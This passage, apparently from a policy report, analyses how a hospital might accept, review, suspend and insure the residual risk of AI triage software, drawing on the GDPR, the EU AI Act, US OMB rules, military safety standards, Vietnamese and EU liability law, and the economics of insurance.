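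The committee only advises agencies, which keep "full decision-making authority and accountability", according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. An agency can go ahead against the advice, so the review works best if the advice and the agency's response are public.

### Consulting the data protection authority

Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts a high-risk use of personal data. The requirement applies when the organisation's impact assessment shows that the use would create a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. The authority's powers go beyond giving advice.

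Read literally, this describes inherent risk, so the hospital would have to consult even if its safeguards worked perfectly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reads it more narrowly. Its *Prior Consultation* explains that organisations must consult the regulator when high risks remain after safeguards. The GDPR's preamble supports this reading, because it refers to high risks that the organisation cannot mitigate with available technology at a reasonable cost.

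The authority has up to eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases, to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, for example because the hospital has not identified or reduced the risk well enough. It can also use its other powers, which include banning the processing. If the authority does not respond, the hospital cannot treat this as approval, because the authority may still intervene later.

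During an eight-week wait for an answer, nurses would continue to triage patients alone, which would lead to about 0.2 additional serious harms on average. That is a small increase to accept if the hospital has real doubts about its estimate. But a data protection authority is unlikely to know how many triage errors are normal, so the hospital should not treat the authority's reply as a clinical judgement.

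### When to suspend use

Article 26 of the AI Act gives deployers duties of their own, which start in December 2027 at the earliest. The hospital will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

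Here the Act takes its definition of "risk" from EU product law, where it means a potential for harm beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose. The duty to suspend therefore depends on the same undefined idea of acceptability as Article 9. This leaves room to compare the software with the alternative.

The duty to suspend may not apply if nurses stop checking the rankings properly, because the hospital is then no longer following the instructions. The hospital would still be breaking its duty to follow them, and patients would be in just as much danger. If the catch rate fell to 60%, the expected total could rise to 5.2 serious harms a year, counting updates, and the hospital should switch the software off whatever the cause.

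The hospital should need much less evidence to suspend the software than to abandon it, because a suspension can be reversed. One day without the software leads to about 0.004 more serious harms (1.4 a year divided by 365). When staff suspect a faulty update, suspending the software for a day is therefore worthwhile if this has better than about a 1 in 260 chance of preventing one serious harm. The nurse in charge of a night shift should be able to suspend the software immediately, but restarting it should require a more senior person's approval.

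All this assumes that nurses can still rank patients without the software. If the hospital had cut its staff, or its nurses had not ranked patients unaided for a year, the number of harms when nurses rank alone could be well above 4. Regular practice without the software would keep suspending it a realistic option.

### Comply, waive or stop

US federal agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. They had to stop any use that did not comply. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set these rules a year earlier in its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

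There are three ways to avoid stopping, apart from complying:

- **Run a pilot.** Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. People should be able to opt out "when possible", which it seldom is in an emergency department.
- **Get a waiver.** The chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OMB requires officers to recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.
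- **Reclassify the system.** An agency can decide that a use is not high-impact after all.

*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a FedScoop report based on enquiries to 28 agencies, found that agencies responded to the deadline in different ways. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. NASA had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use, and several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published updated inventories.

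The deadline clearly made some agencies stop using systems, but others reclassified their systems instead of changing them. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses, one of them Microsoft's Copilot for office work. Reclassifying Copilot seems reasonable, because an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. Reclassifying hiring tools is more doubtful. In August 2026, the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). If such a tool reduced 500 applicants to 20, it would look very much like the principal basis for rejecting the other 480, even if a person chose among the 20.

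Waivers were rare in April, but they could become more important. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Critics quoted in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) object that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions presumably still apply to waivers of the minimum practices. Those conditions do not seem to cover waivers of the department's own bans, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance.

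OMB's rules require an agency that cannot properly reduce a risk to stop using the system. The 2022 New South Wales framework set a test at an earlier stage. Project teams were not to proceed if AI would not improve on existing approaches or if they had never considered an alternative without AI. The hospital should abandon the software if no practicable change would make it safer than a properly staffed nursing team. Money already spent on the software should not affect that decision.

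### Who may sign

MIL-STD-882E grades each risk as high, serious, medium or low, and under Defense Department rules the grade determines who can accept the risk. A program manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk needs sign-off from a program executive officer, who usually oversees several programs, and a high risk needs sign-off from the acquisition executive of a military department, such as the Army or Navy.

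This arrangement makes it easier to refuse a risk, because senior officials have less to lose than a project's manager if the project is late. It also gives managers a reason to reduce a risk until they can sign for it themselves. On the military scale, the hospital's wrong rankings would almost certainly be a high risk, because they cause severe injuries several times over the system's life.

The standard also deals with missing evidence. It requires more thorough work on software that has more control over a system and could do more damage. If engineers don't complete that work for the most critical software, the manager must either pay for it or seek acceptance of a high risk. The hospital could apply the same rule to the untested 2% estimate for faulty updates, so that only the board could accept that risk until someone tests how the provider releases updates.

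Because each risk receives its own grade, a manager could sign for many small risks that together are too large. Whoever signs for the largest risk should therefore also sign for the total.

OMB takes nearly the opposite approach. It wants trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, preferably those accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve. These officials know the work best, but they also want the project to succeed. OMB partly offsets this conflict by requiring an independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts the risk. The Department of Energy has waived that review for a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the department does not class the tool as high-impact.

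Under the New South Wales Government's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024), executives are accountable for accepting residual risks. The government's 2022 framework also required four different people to take responsibility, one each for the use of the AI's output, the project's outcomes, the system's technical performance and its data.

The hospital's board is the right body to give final approval, but its members will not know how much time nurses have to check rankings. They should have a written opinion from the head of emergency nursing, who should be free to say no.

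### Accepting a risk on behalf of others

The person who accepts a risk seldom bears the harm, however senior they are. The Defense Department's standard addresses this by requiring a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. In the military, the users are often the people in danger. A hospital that copied the rule word for word would consult nurses but leave out patients, who are the ones in danger and most need a say.

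The table of responsibilities in the New South Wales guidance lists product owners as consulted when executives accept a residual risk, but gives the public no role at that point. The "users" in the guidance are the agency's own staff.

A patient representative cannot consent for 50,000 people, many of whom would disagree with one another. Representatives who attend every meeting may also come to think like the managers. But if the hospital needed their agreement, it would have to explain in plain language why it considers 2.6 serious harms a year acceptable, and the representatives could ask why it had rejected a safeguard.

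Individual patients also need some protection. Paul Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman, told the inquiry that people should know when an automated system has materially affected a decision about them and should be able to challenge it, perhaps by having a person decide again. In an emergency department, a complaint months later would come too late, so a patient who feels worse should be able to ask a nurse for a new ranking on the spot. This might also catch some of the remaining errors.

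### How long an acceptance should last

If an acceptance of risk has no end date, the software keeps running unless someone objects. If it has one, the software's supporters must justify its use again. OMB's annual recertification of waivers works this way, and the hospital could let its acceptance lapse after 12 months.

Annual renewal can become a formality, especially when nothing has visibly gone wrong. A year without a faulty update is almost no evidence about the risk of one, so the hospital should require new information for each renewal, such as the results of a fresh test with planted errors and a list of every update since the previous renewal.

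The board could also accept a risk for a shorter period while someone fixes it. If the provider needed six months to build a way to test updates at one site, running the software unchanged until then would be expected to cause 1.3 serious harms, compared with 2 if nurses worked without it. Accepting the risk for six months would be sensible, provided the permission ended on schedule even if the provider missed the deadline.

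### Events that should reopen the decision

Some events should reopen the decision before the expiry date. New South Wales agencies must repeat their assessment when a system's features, data, purpose or decision context change, according to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*. Systems already in use when the latest framework was introduced need a new assessment only if they have changed greatly, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*.

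Neither rule clearly covers a system that stays the same while the people around it change. Miller warned the inquiry about "creeping complacency", in which staff check a machine less carefully once they have seen that it is usually right. The GDPR rule is broader, because it requires an organisation to review its data protection assessment at least when the risk changes. A fall in the nurses' catch rate would require a review even if nobody had changed the software.

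The hospital needs a threshold for such a trigger. If it tries updates at one site first, it would reach its limit of 2.5 when nurses caught about 76% of errors. It could therefore reopen the decision whenever nurses caught 75 or fewer of 100 planted errors. This test would raise a false alarm about one time in eight if the true rate was still 80%, and it would miss a fall to 70% about one time in nine. A false alarm leads only to another test, so the hospital can tolerate a few.

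Counting serious harms would be a much worse way to detect a change. Wrong rankings cause 2 serious harms a year on average, and 5 or more would occur in about 5% of years even if nothing had changed. If the true rate doubled to 4 a year, most years would still have fewer than 5. The hospital should investigate every serious harm to find its cause, but it should check the system without waiting for the annual count to rise.

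The list of events should include a new underlying model, a change in the mix of patients, and a serious fault at another hospital with the same software. It should also include improvements in the alternatives to the software. If better staffing reduced the harm under care by nurses alone from 4 a year to 1.5, software that causes 2.1 would no longer be worth using, even though it would still be within the board's limit.

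## What insurance does to a residual risk and when it is needed

A wrong ranking can injure a patient and cost the hospital a lot of money. In return for a yearly premium, a liability insurer pays damages that the hospital owes to people it has harmed. This does not make patients safer unless the insurer also gets the hospital to be more careful.

### The €64 million year

Suppose each serious harm costs the hospital group €2 million in damages, the same value it puts on preventing one. At 2.6 serious harms a year, it would pay €5.2 million a year on average. An ordinary year with 2 harms would cost €4 million. In the one year in 50 when an update is faulty, about 32 serious harms would cost €64 million, but the group has only €20 million in reserves.

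The hospital could buy a policy that pays up to €50 million of a year's damages after the hospital has paid the first €10 million (the deductible). In the bad year, the hospital would pay the deductible plus the €4 million above the policy's limit. Its reserves could cover this €14 million.

In nearly all other years, damages would stay below €10 million and the insurer would pay nothing. Averaged over all years, it would pay about €1 million a year, and it would charge more than that to cover its own costs.

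| | No insurance | Insurance | Trying each update at one site first, no insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected serious harms per year | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Average damages per year | €5.2m | €5.2m | €4.2m |
| Damages in a year with a faulty update | €64m | €64m | €16m |
| Amount left for the hospital to pay that year | €64m | €14m | €16m |
| Amount beyond its reserves | €44m | None | None |

Insurance and the safeguard in the last column protect the hospital's finances about equally well, but only the safeguard protects patients, preventing about one serious harm every two years. But if the safeguard failed to stop a faulty update from spreading, the hospital would still face the full €64 million, so it has good reason to use both.

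The hospital should record harm to patients and cost to itself on separate lines of its risk register. A register that records only money would hide the difference between them, because insurance would reduce the cost of the worst year from €64 million to €14 million. The draft standard prEN 18228 avoids the problem by excluding risks to organisations.

Insurance can still help patients indirectly. Nurses working alone cause 4 serious harms a year, which would cost €8 million on average, but the yearly cost would exceed the hospital's reserves less than once in 300 years. A finance director worried about bankruptcy might therefore prefer nurses alone, even though they harm more patients. If insurance covered years when costs exceeded the reserves, the hospital could afford to choose the safer option.

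### Does insurance make a risk acceptable?

Having insurance does not show that a residual risk is acceptable. The policy may not pay for every harm, injured patients may not receive full compensation, and those who do may still be worse off.

The policy may not cover all the damages. If nurses caught only 60% of errors, a faulty update would harm about 60 people, and wrong rankings would harm another 4. Damages would total €128 million. After the insurer had paid €50 million and the hospital had spent its reserves, patients would still be owed €58 million.

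Even a large enough policy pays only when the hospital is liable and the patient makes a claim. A patient who waited too long may never learn that the ranking was wrong. Many legal systems also require the patient to prove that someone's fault caused the injury. The European Commission warned in 2022 that the opacity of some AI systems can make this excessively difficult. If only half of the hospital's injured patients could prove their case, its average damages would fall to €2.6 million a year, but the number of people injured would stay the same.

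Money also can't repair every harm. It can pay for a damaged car or replace lost wages, but it can't bring back a patient who died waiting or give a rejected applicant the job. Legal compensation for a death may leave out the value of the life itself. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a proposal that never became law, would have based this compensation on medical costs, earnings lost before death, funeral costs and support for dependants. For a retired patient with no dependants who died quickly, this could come to little more than the cost of the funeral. An insurer would then have almost no financial reason to demand better protection for such patients.

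Even if money could repair the harm completely, the patients would still not have agreed to the exchange, and many people would refuse to give up the use of their legs for €2 million. The hospital could also have prevented some of the injuries. Its ALARP rule would still require the second clinical review, because insurance doesn't change the review's cost or the harm it prevents.

The argument works best for small financial losses. If a bank's software overcharges customers by €50 and the bank refunds them with interest, little harm remains, but the bank hardly needs insurance to pay such refunds.

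### When losses exceed the reserves

The hospital needs insurance for losses it could not pay itself, such as the €44 million by which the bad year exceeds its reserves. It doesn't need insurance for its ordinary losses of about €4 million a year. If it insured those, it would pay the insurer about €4 million a year plus the insurer's costs and profit, and get about €4 million back.

The limit and the deductible should follow from this. A policy that paid only the first €10 million of damages would be little use after a faulty update, though it would look generous because the hospital would claim on it nearly every year. A public hospital may need less cover if the government has committed to paying its damages. The hospital should get that commitment in writing, because an injured patient can rely much less on an expectation that the government will help.

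### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000. A strictly liable person who thinks only about money therefore chooses how much to spend on safety by minimising:

cost of safety + probability of an accident × the smaller of assets and harm

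Parties that cannot pay for all the harm they could cause count only part of it, although society would want them to count all of it. They may therefore spend too little on safety, or take up an activity they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

They also have less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Similarly, in the bad year the hospital would lose its €20 million reserves without insurance and pay €14 million with it, so the policy saves it only €6 million. The other €44 million that the insurer pays goes to patients who would otherwise receive nothing for that part of their claim.

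A hospital concerned only with its own money might therefore refuse to pay a premium of more than €1 million a year, because insurance would save it far less than that on average. Boards also worry about closure and public anger, so insurance is more attractive to them than this calculation suggests. But organisations with weaker finances gain less from insurance, even though the people they harm need it more.

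Small software companies can have the same problem. The hospital's contract might require the triage company to repay any damages caused by a faulty update, but if the company has €5 million, it can repay at most that amount. If the same update reached 100 hospital groups, the damages would be about €6 billion, and all the groups would be claiming against the same €5 million. The hospital should therefore ask what insurance or assets support the company's promise to repay, and how many other customers have received the same promise.

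*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways to deal with organisations that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. A minimum asset requirement keeps these organisations out, including some that would have done more good than harm. Compulsory insurance lets them take part if they can afford the premium. It can also bring what they pay closer to the harm they are expected to cause. For example, a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm has an expected liability of only $1,000, because they can't pay more than they own, while the expected harm is $10,000. If the law required $500,000 of cover, the premium would be $5,000.

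Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed one of Shavell's assumptions, so that people's precautions affected the size of the harm instead of its likelihood. They found that a complete ban on those who cannot pay could then be the best policy. Trying updates at one site first is a precaution that affects the size of the harm, since it limits how many patients a fault can reach. But a ban would be a poor solution for the hospital, because its patients would go back to triage by nurses alone, which is more dangerous.

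Victims can also be protected through their own insurance or a public fund, without insuring whoever harms them. Emergency patients are unlikely to insure themselves against triage software they have never heard of, so a fund would suit them better. But the fund gives the hospital no reason to become safer unless the hospital's contributions depend on its risk.

### Liability without fault in Vietnam

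Under a fault rule, a hospital that takes proper care owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it has less need for insurance. Under strict liability, it must pay even if it did nothing wrong. Because residual risk is largely the harm that remains after reasonable care, strict liability can make the hospital liable for nearly all of it.

Vietnam has adopted such a rule for high-risk AI in a law that took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 29, a deployer must compensate the victim if damage occurs, even if it ran the high-risk system according to the regulations (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, government translation). A hospital in Vietnam could therefore follow every rule and still owe damages for all 2.6 serious harms a year, assuming that its triage software counts as high-risk.

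The deployer doesn't have to pay if the damage was entirely the victim's intentional fault, or if it resulted from force majeure or happened in an emergency. The emergency exception could be a problem in an emergency department, because triage patients would have no protection under the rule if every medical emergency counted. VGP translates the term as "a state of emergency", which suggests a public crisis such as a flood, and this is the more sensible reading. Under a separate provision, hackers must pay for the damage they cause, and a deployer or provider whose fault let them in is jointly liable.

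After paying the victim, the hospital may ask the provider to reimburse it, but the translations differ on when. Viet Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces the text from the Official Gazette, allows this "if there is an agreement between the parties". VGP's translation has "subject to any agreement", which could mean that the hospital may claim unless its contract prevents it. A hospital should assume it needs an agreement and put a right to reimbursement in its contract, especially for faulty updates, which it can do little to prevent.

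Vietnam's law makes deployers liable and makes it much easier for a patient to know whom to claim against. But it only encourages providers and deployers to buy liability insurance or make other arrangements to pay compensation, so a hospital with €20 million could still face €64 million in claims and have no way to pay the rest.

### Europe's abandoned plan for compulsory insurance

In a 2020 resolution, adopted by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and requiring them to hold insurance. "Operators" included the organisation that uses a system and, in some cases, the company that keeps it running. Existing compulsory insurance would have counted if it provided enough cover.

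The plan would have protected the hospital's patients less well than this suggests. It capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million, which people harmed by "the same operation" of a system had to share, but it didn't define "operation". If a faulty update counted as one operation, its 30 victims would have received at most about €67,000 each, whereas each could have received up to €2 million if every ranking counted separately. The proposal encouraged countries to set up temporary compensation funds for accidents with many victims, although Parliament opposed using public money at EU level to fill gaps in insurance.

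The hospital might have escaped strict liability. Parliament left the list of high-risk systems blank, and described high-risk AI as endangering people at random, such as passers-by in a public square. It contrasted them with people who have usually consented, such as surgical patients in a hospital. Triage patients are in a hospital too, but few have consented to the software, so in this respect they are more like the passers-by.

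The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive was more cautious. It kept the requirement to prove fault but made proof easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the AI system's output. It left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review, partly because the products that might justify them were not yet widely available.

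Even the easier rules on proof might not have helped the hospital's patients. The proposal excluded harm from decisions that a person makes after considering an AI system's advice. The Commission reasoned that the patient could then trace the harm to a human decision, as in a case without AI. That reasoning is too optimistic when a nurse approves hundreds of rankings in a shift. Having a nurse check the rankings would have made patients safer, but it could also have prevented them from using the easier rules, leaving them to prove that an overworked nurse was negligent.

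The directive never became law. In February 2025, the Commission said it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The withdrawal became official in October 2025, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for legislation after incidents with AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that EU lawmakers were divided over bringing the rules back.

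### The new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and now covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June, so some may be late.

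Under these rules, an injured patient could claim against the triage company without proving that it was careless. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the patient could also claim for psychological harm. But the product must be defective. An update that suddenly ranks urgent patients last looks like a clear defect. A single wrong ranking is harder to call a defect if the company had disclosed that its software ranks 1 patient in 1,000 too low. Patients may therefore find it easier to claim for the 0.6 serious harms a year from updates than for the 2 from ordinary errors.

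The rules also don't help everyone a high-risk system harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. Someone who loses money because a credit system wrongly refused them a loan would probably need a different legal basis for a claim.

Strict liability gives the triage company a strong reason to insure itself, but a patient's right to €2 million is worth little if the company is bankrupt. The hospital could make a certain amount of insurance a condition of the contract. Such a requirement can stop a project if nobody will sell the insurance. Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers restricted terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and major construction projects stalled because bank loans often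 required that cover. Whether insurers will cover AI therefore matters to anyone who makes insurance compulsory.

### Why compulsory insurance is easier for driverless cars

Parliament based its plan on motor insurance, which the EU already makes compulsory. The duty to insure covers the use of a vehicle, so it suits a driverless car nearly as well as an ordinary one. A driverless car still has an owner and a registration number, and a pedestrian it hits has the same need for compensation. Some US states also have funds for people injured by uninsured drivers, which give victims some protection even when an owner ignores the law.

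Insurers also have good data on cars. Swiss Re could compare Waymo's injury claims with those of human drivers because self-driving and human-driven cars have the same kinds of accident, which lead to the same kinds of claim. No comparable record exists for triage software, and an injured patient is much less likely than an injured pedestrian to know what happened.

Insurance Europe's *Key messages on the EC proposal on AILD*, from the European insurers' trade association, opposes compulsory insurance for AI. It argues that AI systems differ too much for one requirement, that premiums would rise, and that authorities have no equivalent of a vehicle register to show who must insure. Insurers benefit from being free to refuse customers, but the first objection is sound, because it would make little sense for a law to require the same cover for a system that triages patients and one that sorts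 job applications.

The objection about registers is weaker for hospitals. Once Article 27 of the AI Act applies, public hospitals will have to notify an authority before they first use triage software, and the authority could ask for proof of insurance then. Compulsory insurance for a few dangerous uses, each with its own minimum cover, would be much more practical than one rule for all high-risk AI.

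### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect customers, charge careful ones less, require safeguards, or refuse to pay when a customer breaks the policy's terms. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurers can act as private regulators in this way. He says they want to reduce losses, attract customers with lower premiums, and distinguish good risks from bad ones.

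Trout cites cars, where insurers paid for crash-safety ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags, which he says contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Insurers deserve some of the credit, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which they fund, still does useful research. But roads, medicine, seat belts and drink-driving laws also improved, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much insurers contributed. Trout also cites a 50% fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after US laws had made employers liable for injuries and insurers had begun sending inspectors. Machines and working practices changed in the same period, so the insurers' contribution is hard to measure here too.

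Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because software, like AI, changes quickly. Insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and many require controls such as multi-factor authentication, where a user needs more than a password to log in. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, says that insurers' nervousness in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should treat AI the same way and make good risk management a condition of cover.

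This is good evidence that insurers can get companies to adopt a safeguard, but weaker evidence that customers suffer fewer attacks as a result. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but an insurer can profit by raising premiums or excluding bad risks while the number of attacks stays the same. The best test would compare similar companies with and without insurance over time.

Trout's nuclear example shows that insurers can sometimes estimate rare risks well with little data. By the 1970s, insurers put the rate of serious incidents at about 1 in 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. A US government report had estimated 1 in 20,000. An insurer with its own money at stake might likewise question the hospital's untested estimate of 2% for faulty updates, and that scrutiny would be valuable even if the hospital never bought the policy.

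Insurers have also made risks worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some guaranteed complex mortgage investments they didn't understand, which made those investments look safer and attracted more buyers. A hospital should therefore not treat a software company's insurance certificate as evidence that the software is safe.

### What the insurer can see

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the consequences. Shavell found that its effect depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If insurers can, and set premiums accordingly, compulsory insurance leads customers to take the right amount of care. If insurers can't, customers with full cover may take less care than they would without insurance.

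For the hospital, for example, a safeguard that prevented all faulty updates would avoid €60 million of damages in one year out of 50, or €1.2 million a year on average. How much of that the hospital itself would save depends on who would otherwise have paid the damages.

| The hospital's position | Its average saving per year from preventing faulty updates |
|---|---|
| Enough money to pay all damages, no insurance | €1.2m |
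| €20m in reserves, no insurance | €0.32m |
| €20m in reserves, insured, same premium whatever it does | €0.2m |
| €20m in reserves, insured, lower premium for the safeguard | €1.2m |

Without insurance, a faulty update would raise the hospital's costs that year from €4 million to the full €20 million in reserves. With insurance, it would raise them to only €14 million, so the hospital has even less reason to prevent it. If the insurer lowers the premium to match the reduced risk, the hospital saves another €1 million a year. A safeguard costing €1 million a year would then make financial sense, although it wouldn't in either of the two rows above.

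This also partly resolves the disagreement between Trout and the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. Trout accepts that moral hazard is a danger but argues that insurance can still reduce harm when a company's incentives were already too weak. He is right about the hospital if its premium reflects its safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts are justified if it doesn't.

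Some safeguards are much easier for an insurer to observe than others. An insurer can check from the installation records whether the hospital tries updates at one site first, but it can't easily see whether a tired nurse reads a ranking before approving it. Shavell makes a similar distinction between a safety device, which an insurer can easily verify, and the quality of staff training, which it may be unable to judge.

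A large deductible gives the hospital a strong financial reason to maintain safeguards that the insurer can't see, such as the nurse check. If nurses began catching only 60% of errors, ordinary wrong rankings would cost another €4 million a year on average. The hospital would pay more than €3 million of this itself because most of it would fall within the €10 million deductible. The deductible does much less to encourage safe updates, since the policy would cover €50 million of the €60 million that a faulty one costs. The insurer should therefore make testing updates a condition of cover.

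Insurers that can't measure how careful a customer is can still charge by how much the customer uses a system. Trout sees this as a useful way to slow AI companies that expand too quickly, but it could increase harm in the hospital. A policy that covered only the software and charged for each patient the software ranked would encourage the hospital to return some patients to nurses working alone, who cause more harm. A policy covering all triage, by nurses or software, would avoid this incentive because the insurer would also pay for the nurses' mistakes.

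Liability insurers also have an interest in avoiding blame, which can conflict with preventing harm. Trout describes cyberattacks after which lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If that happened after a faulty update, the hospital might restart the software without knowing what had gone wrong. The hospital should refuse any policy that would keep an investigator's findings from the staff who run the system, or prevent it from warning other hospitals that use the same software.

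## Whether insurers will cover AI risks

The hospital can transfer the cost of a faulty update only if an insurer will cover it. Insurers refuse some risks at any price, and many American insurers have recently sought permission to exclude AI risks from their ordinary business policies.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers can usually cover a risk if they have enough data on past losses, the losses are independent of each other, the largest possible loss is limited, and customers can afford the premium. These conditions come from a longer list that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also requires losses to be accidental and moral hazard to be low.

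The hospital's two main risks do very differently on these conditions.

| Condition | Wrong rankings | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Enough loss data | Yes, after a few years | No, one is expected every 50 years |
| Independent losses | Mostly | Not if hospitals share the software |
| Limited worst case | Yes | Yes for one hospital, but very large for many at once |
| Affordable premium | Yes | Depends on how many hospitals could be hit together |

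Insurers could easily cover ordinary wrong rankings, but the hospital mainly needs cover for the faulty update, which is much harder to insure.

### Too little data

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. The association found in October 2025 that generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, violated three of Berliner's nine criteria for insurability, strained five and met one. Two of the violated criteria concern the largest possible loss and how much more customers know about their AI than insurers do. CSIS gives the third as the average loss in one passage and the frequency of losses in another, but insurers lack good data on both.

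To show how widely losses vary, CSIS lists a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. This exaggerates the problem a little, because an insurer would price these three kinds of loss separately. A triage error harms patients by delaying treatment, and malpractice insurers already know what such injuries cost, but they don't know how often the software will cause them.

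Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". More claims will give insurers more data, but claims involving older software may be a poor guide to the risks of newer versions.

### The €5 billion update

Suppose one insurer sells the hospital's policy to 100 similar hospital groups. Each policy pays up to €50 million and costs the insurer about €1 million a year on average, so the insurer expects to pay about €100 million a year in total. This expected total is the same whether the groups use separate software or share it, but if they share it, one fault can lead to claims from many groups at once.

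| | 100 groups with separate software | 100 groups sharing one product |
|---|---|---|
| Average payments per year | €100m | €100m |
| Payments in most years | €0–200m | Almost nothing |
| Payments after a faulty update | €50m | €5bn |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 999 years out of 1,000 | €350m | €5bn |
| Yearly cost of holding that money, per group, at 5% | €0.175m | €2.5m |

With shared software, one faulty update costs the insurer €5 billion, or fifty years of expected payments. The insurer can't save up for it, because there is an 18% chance that the update comes within the first ten years, when the insurer would have set aside at most €1 billion.

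The insurer would have to hold the €5 billion from the start, and its investors would want a return on it. If they wanted 5% a year, each hospital group would pay about €3.5 million a year before the insurer's other costs, compared with about €1.2 million if the software were separate. The investors' return would make up €2.5 million of the €3.5 million, using up most of the €2.8 million a year that the software saves each group in damages compared with nurses alone.

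Insurers also learn about the risk more slowly when groups share software. A hundred groups with separate software would have about two faulty updates a year between them, so an insurer could soon check the 2% estimate. If they all used one product, the insurer would wait 50 years on average to see one faulty update.

More than 90% of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey said they needed insurance for AI threats, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But for a hospital group that now pays €5 million a year for liability insurance, 10% more is only €500,000, half of what the policy would cost the insurer in claims alone.

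An insurer can reduce the problem in three ways. It could spread its customers across ten products, so that one fault costs €500 million instead of €5 billion. It could cap its total payout for any one fault at €500 million, though each of the 100 groups would then receive only €5 million. Or it could require every group to try updates at one site first. Each group's damages in a bad year would then be €16 million, of which the insurer would pay €6 million, so its total payout would fall to €600 million. This last option is the best because it also protects patients.

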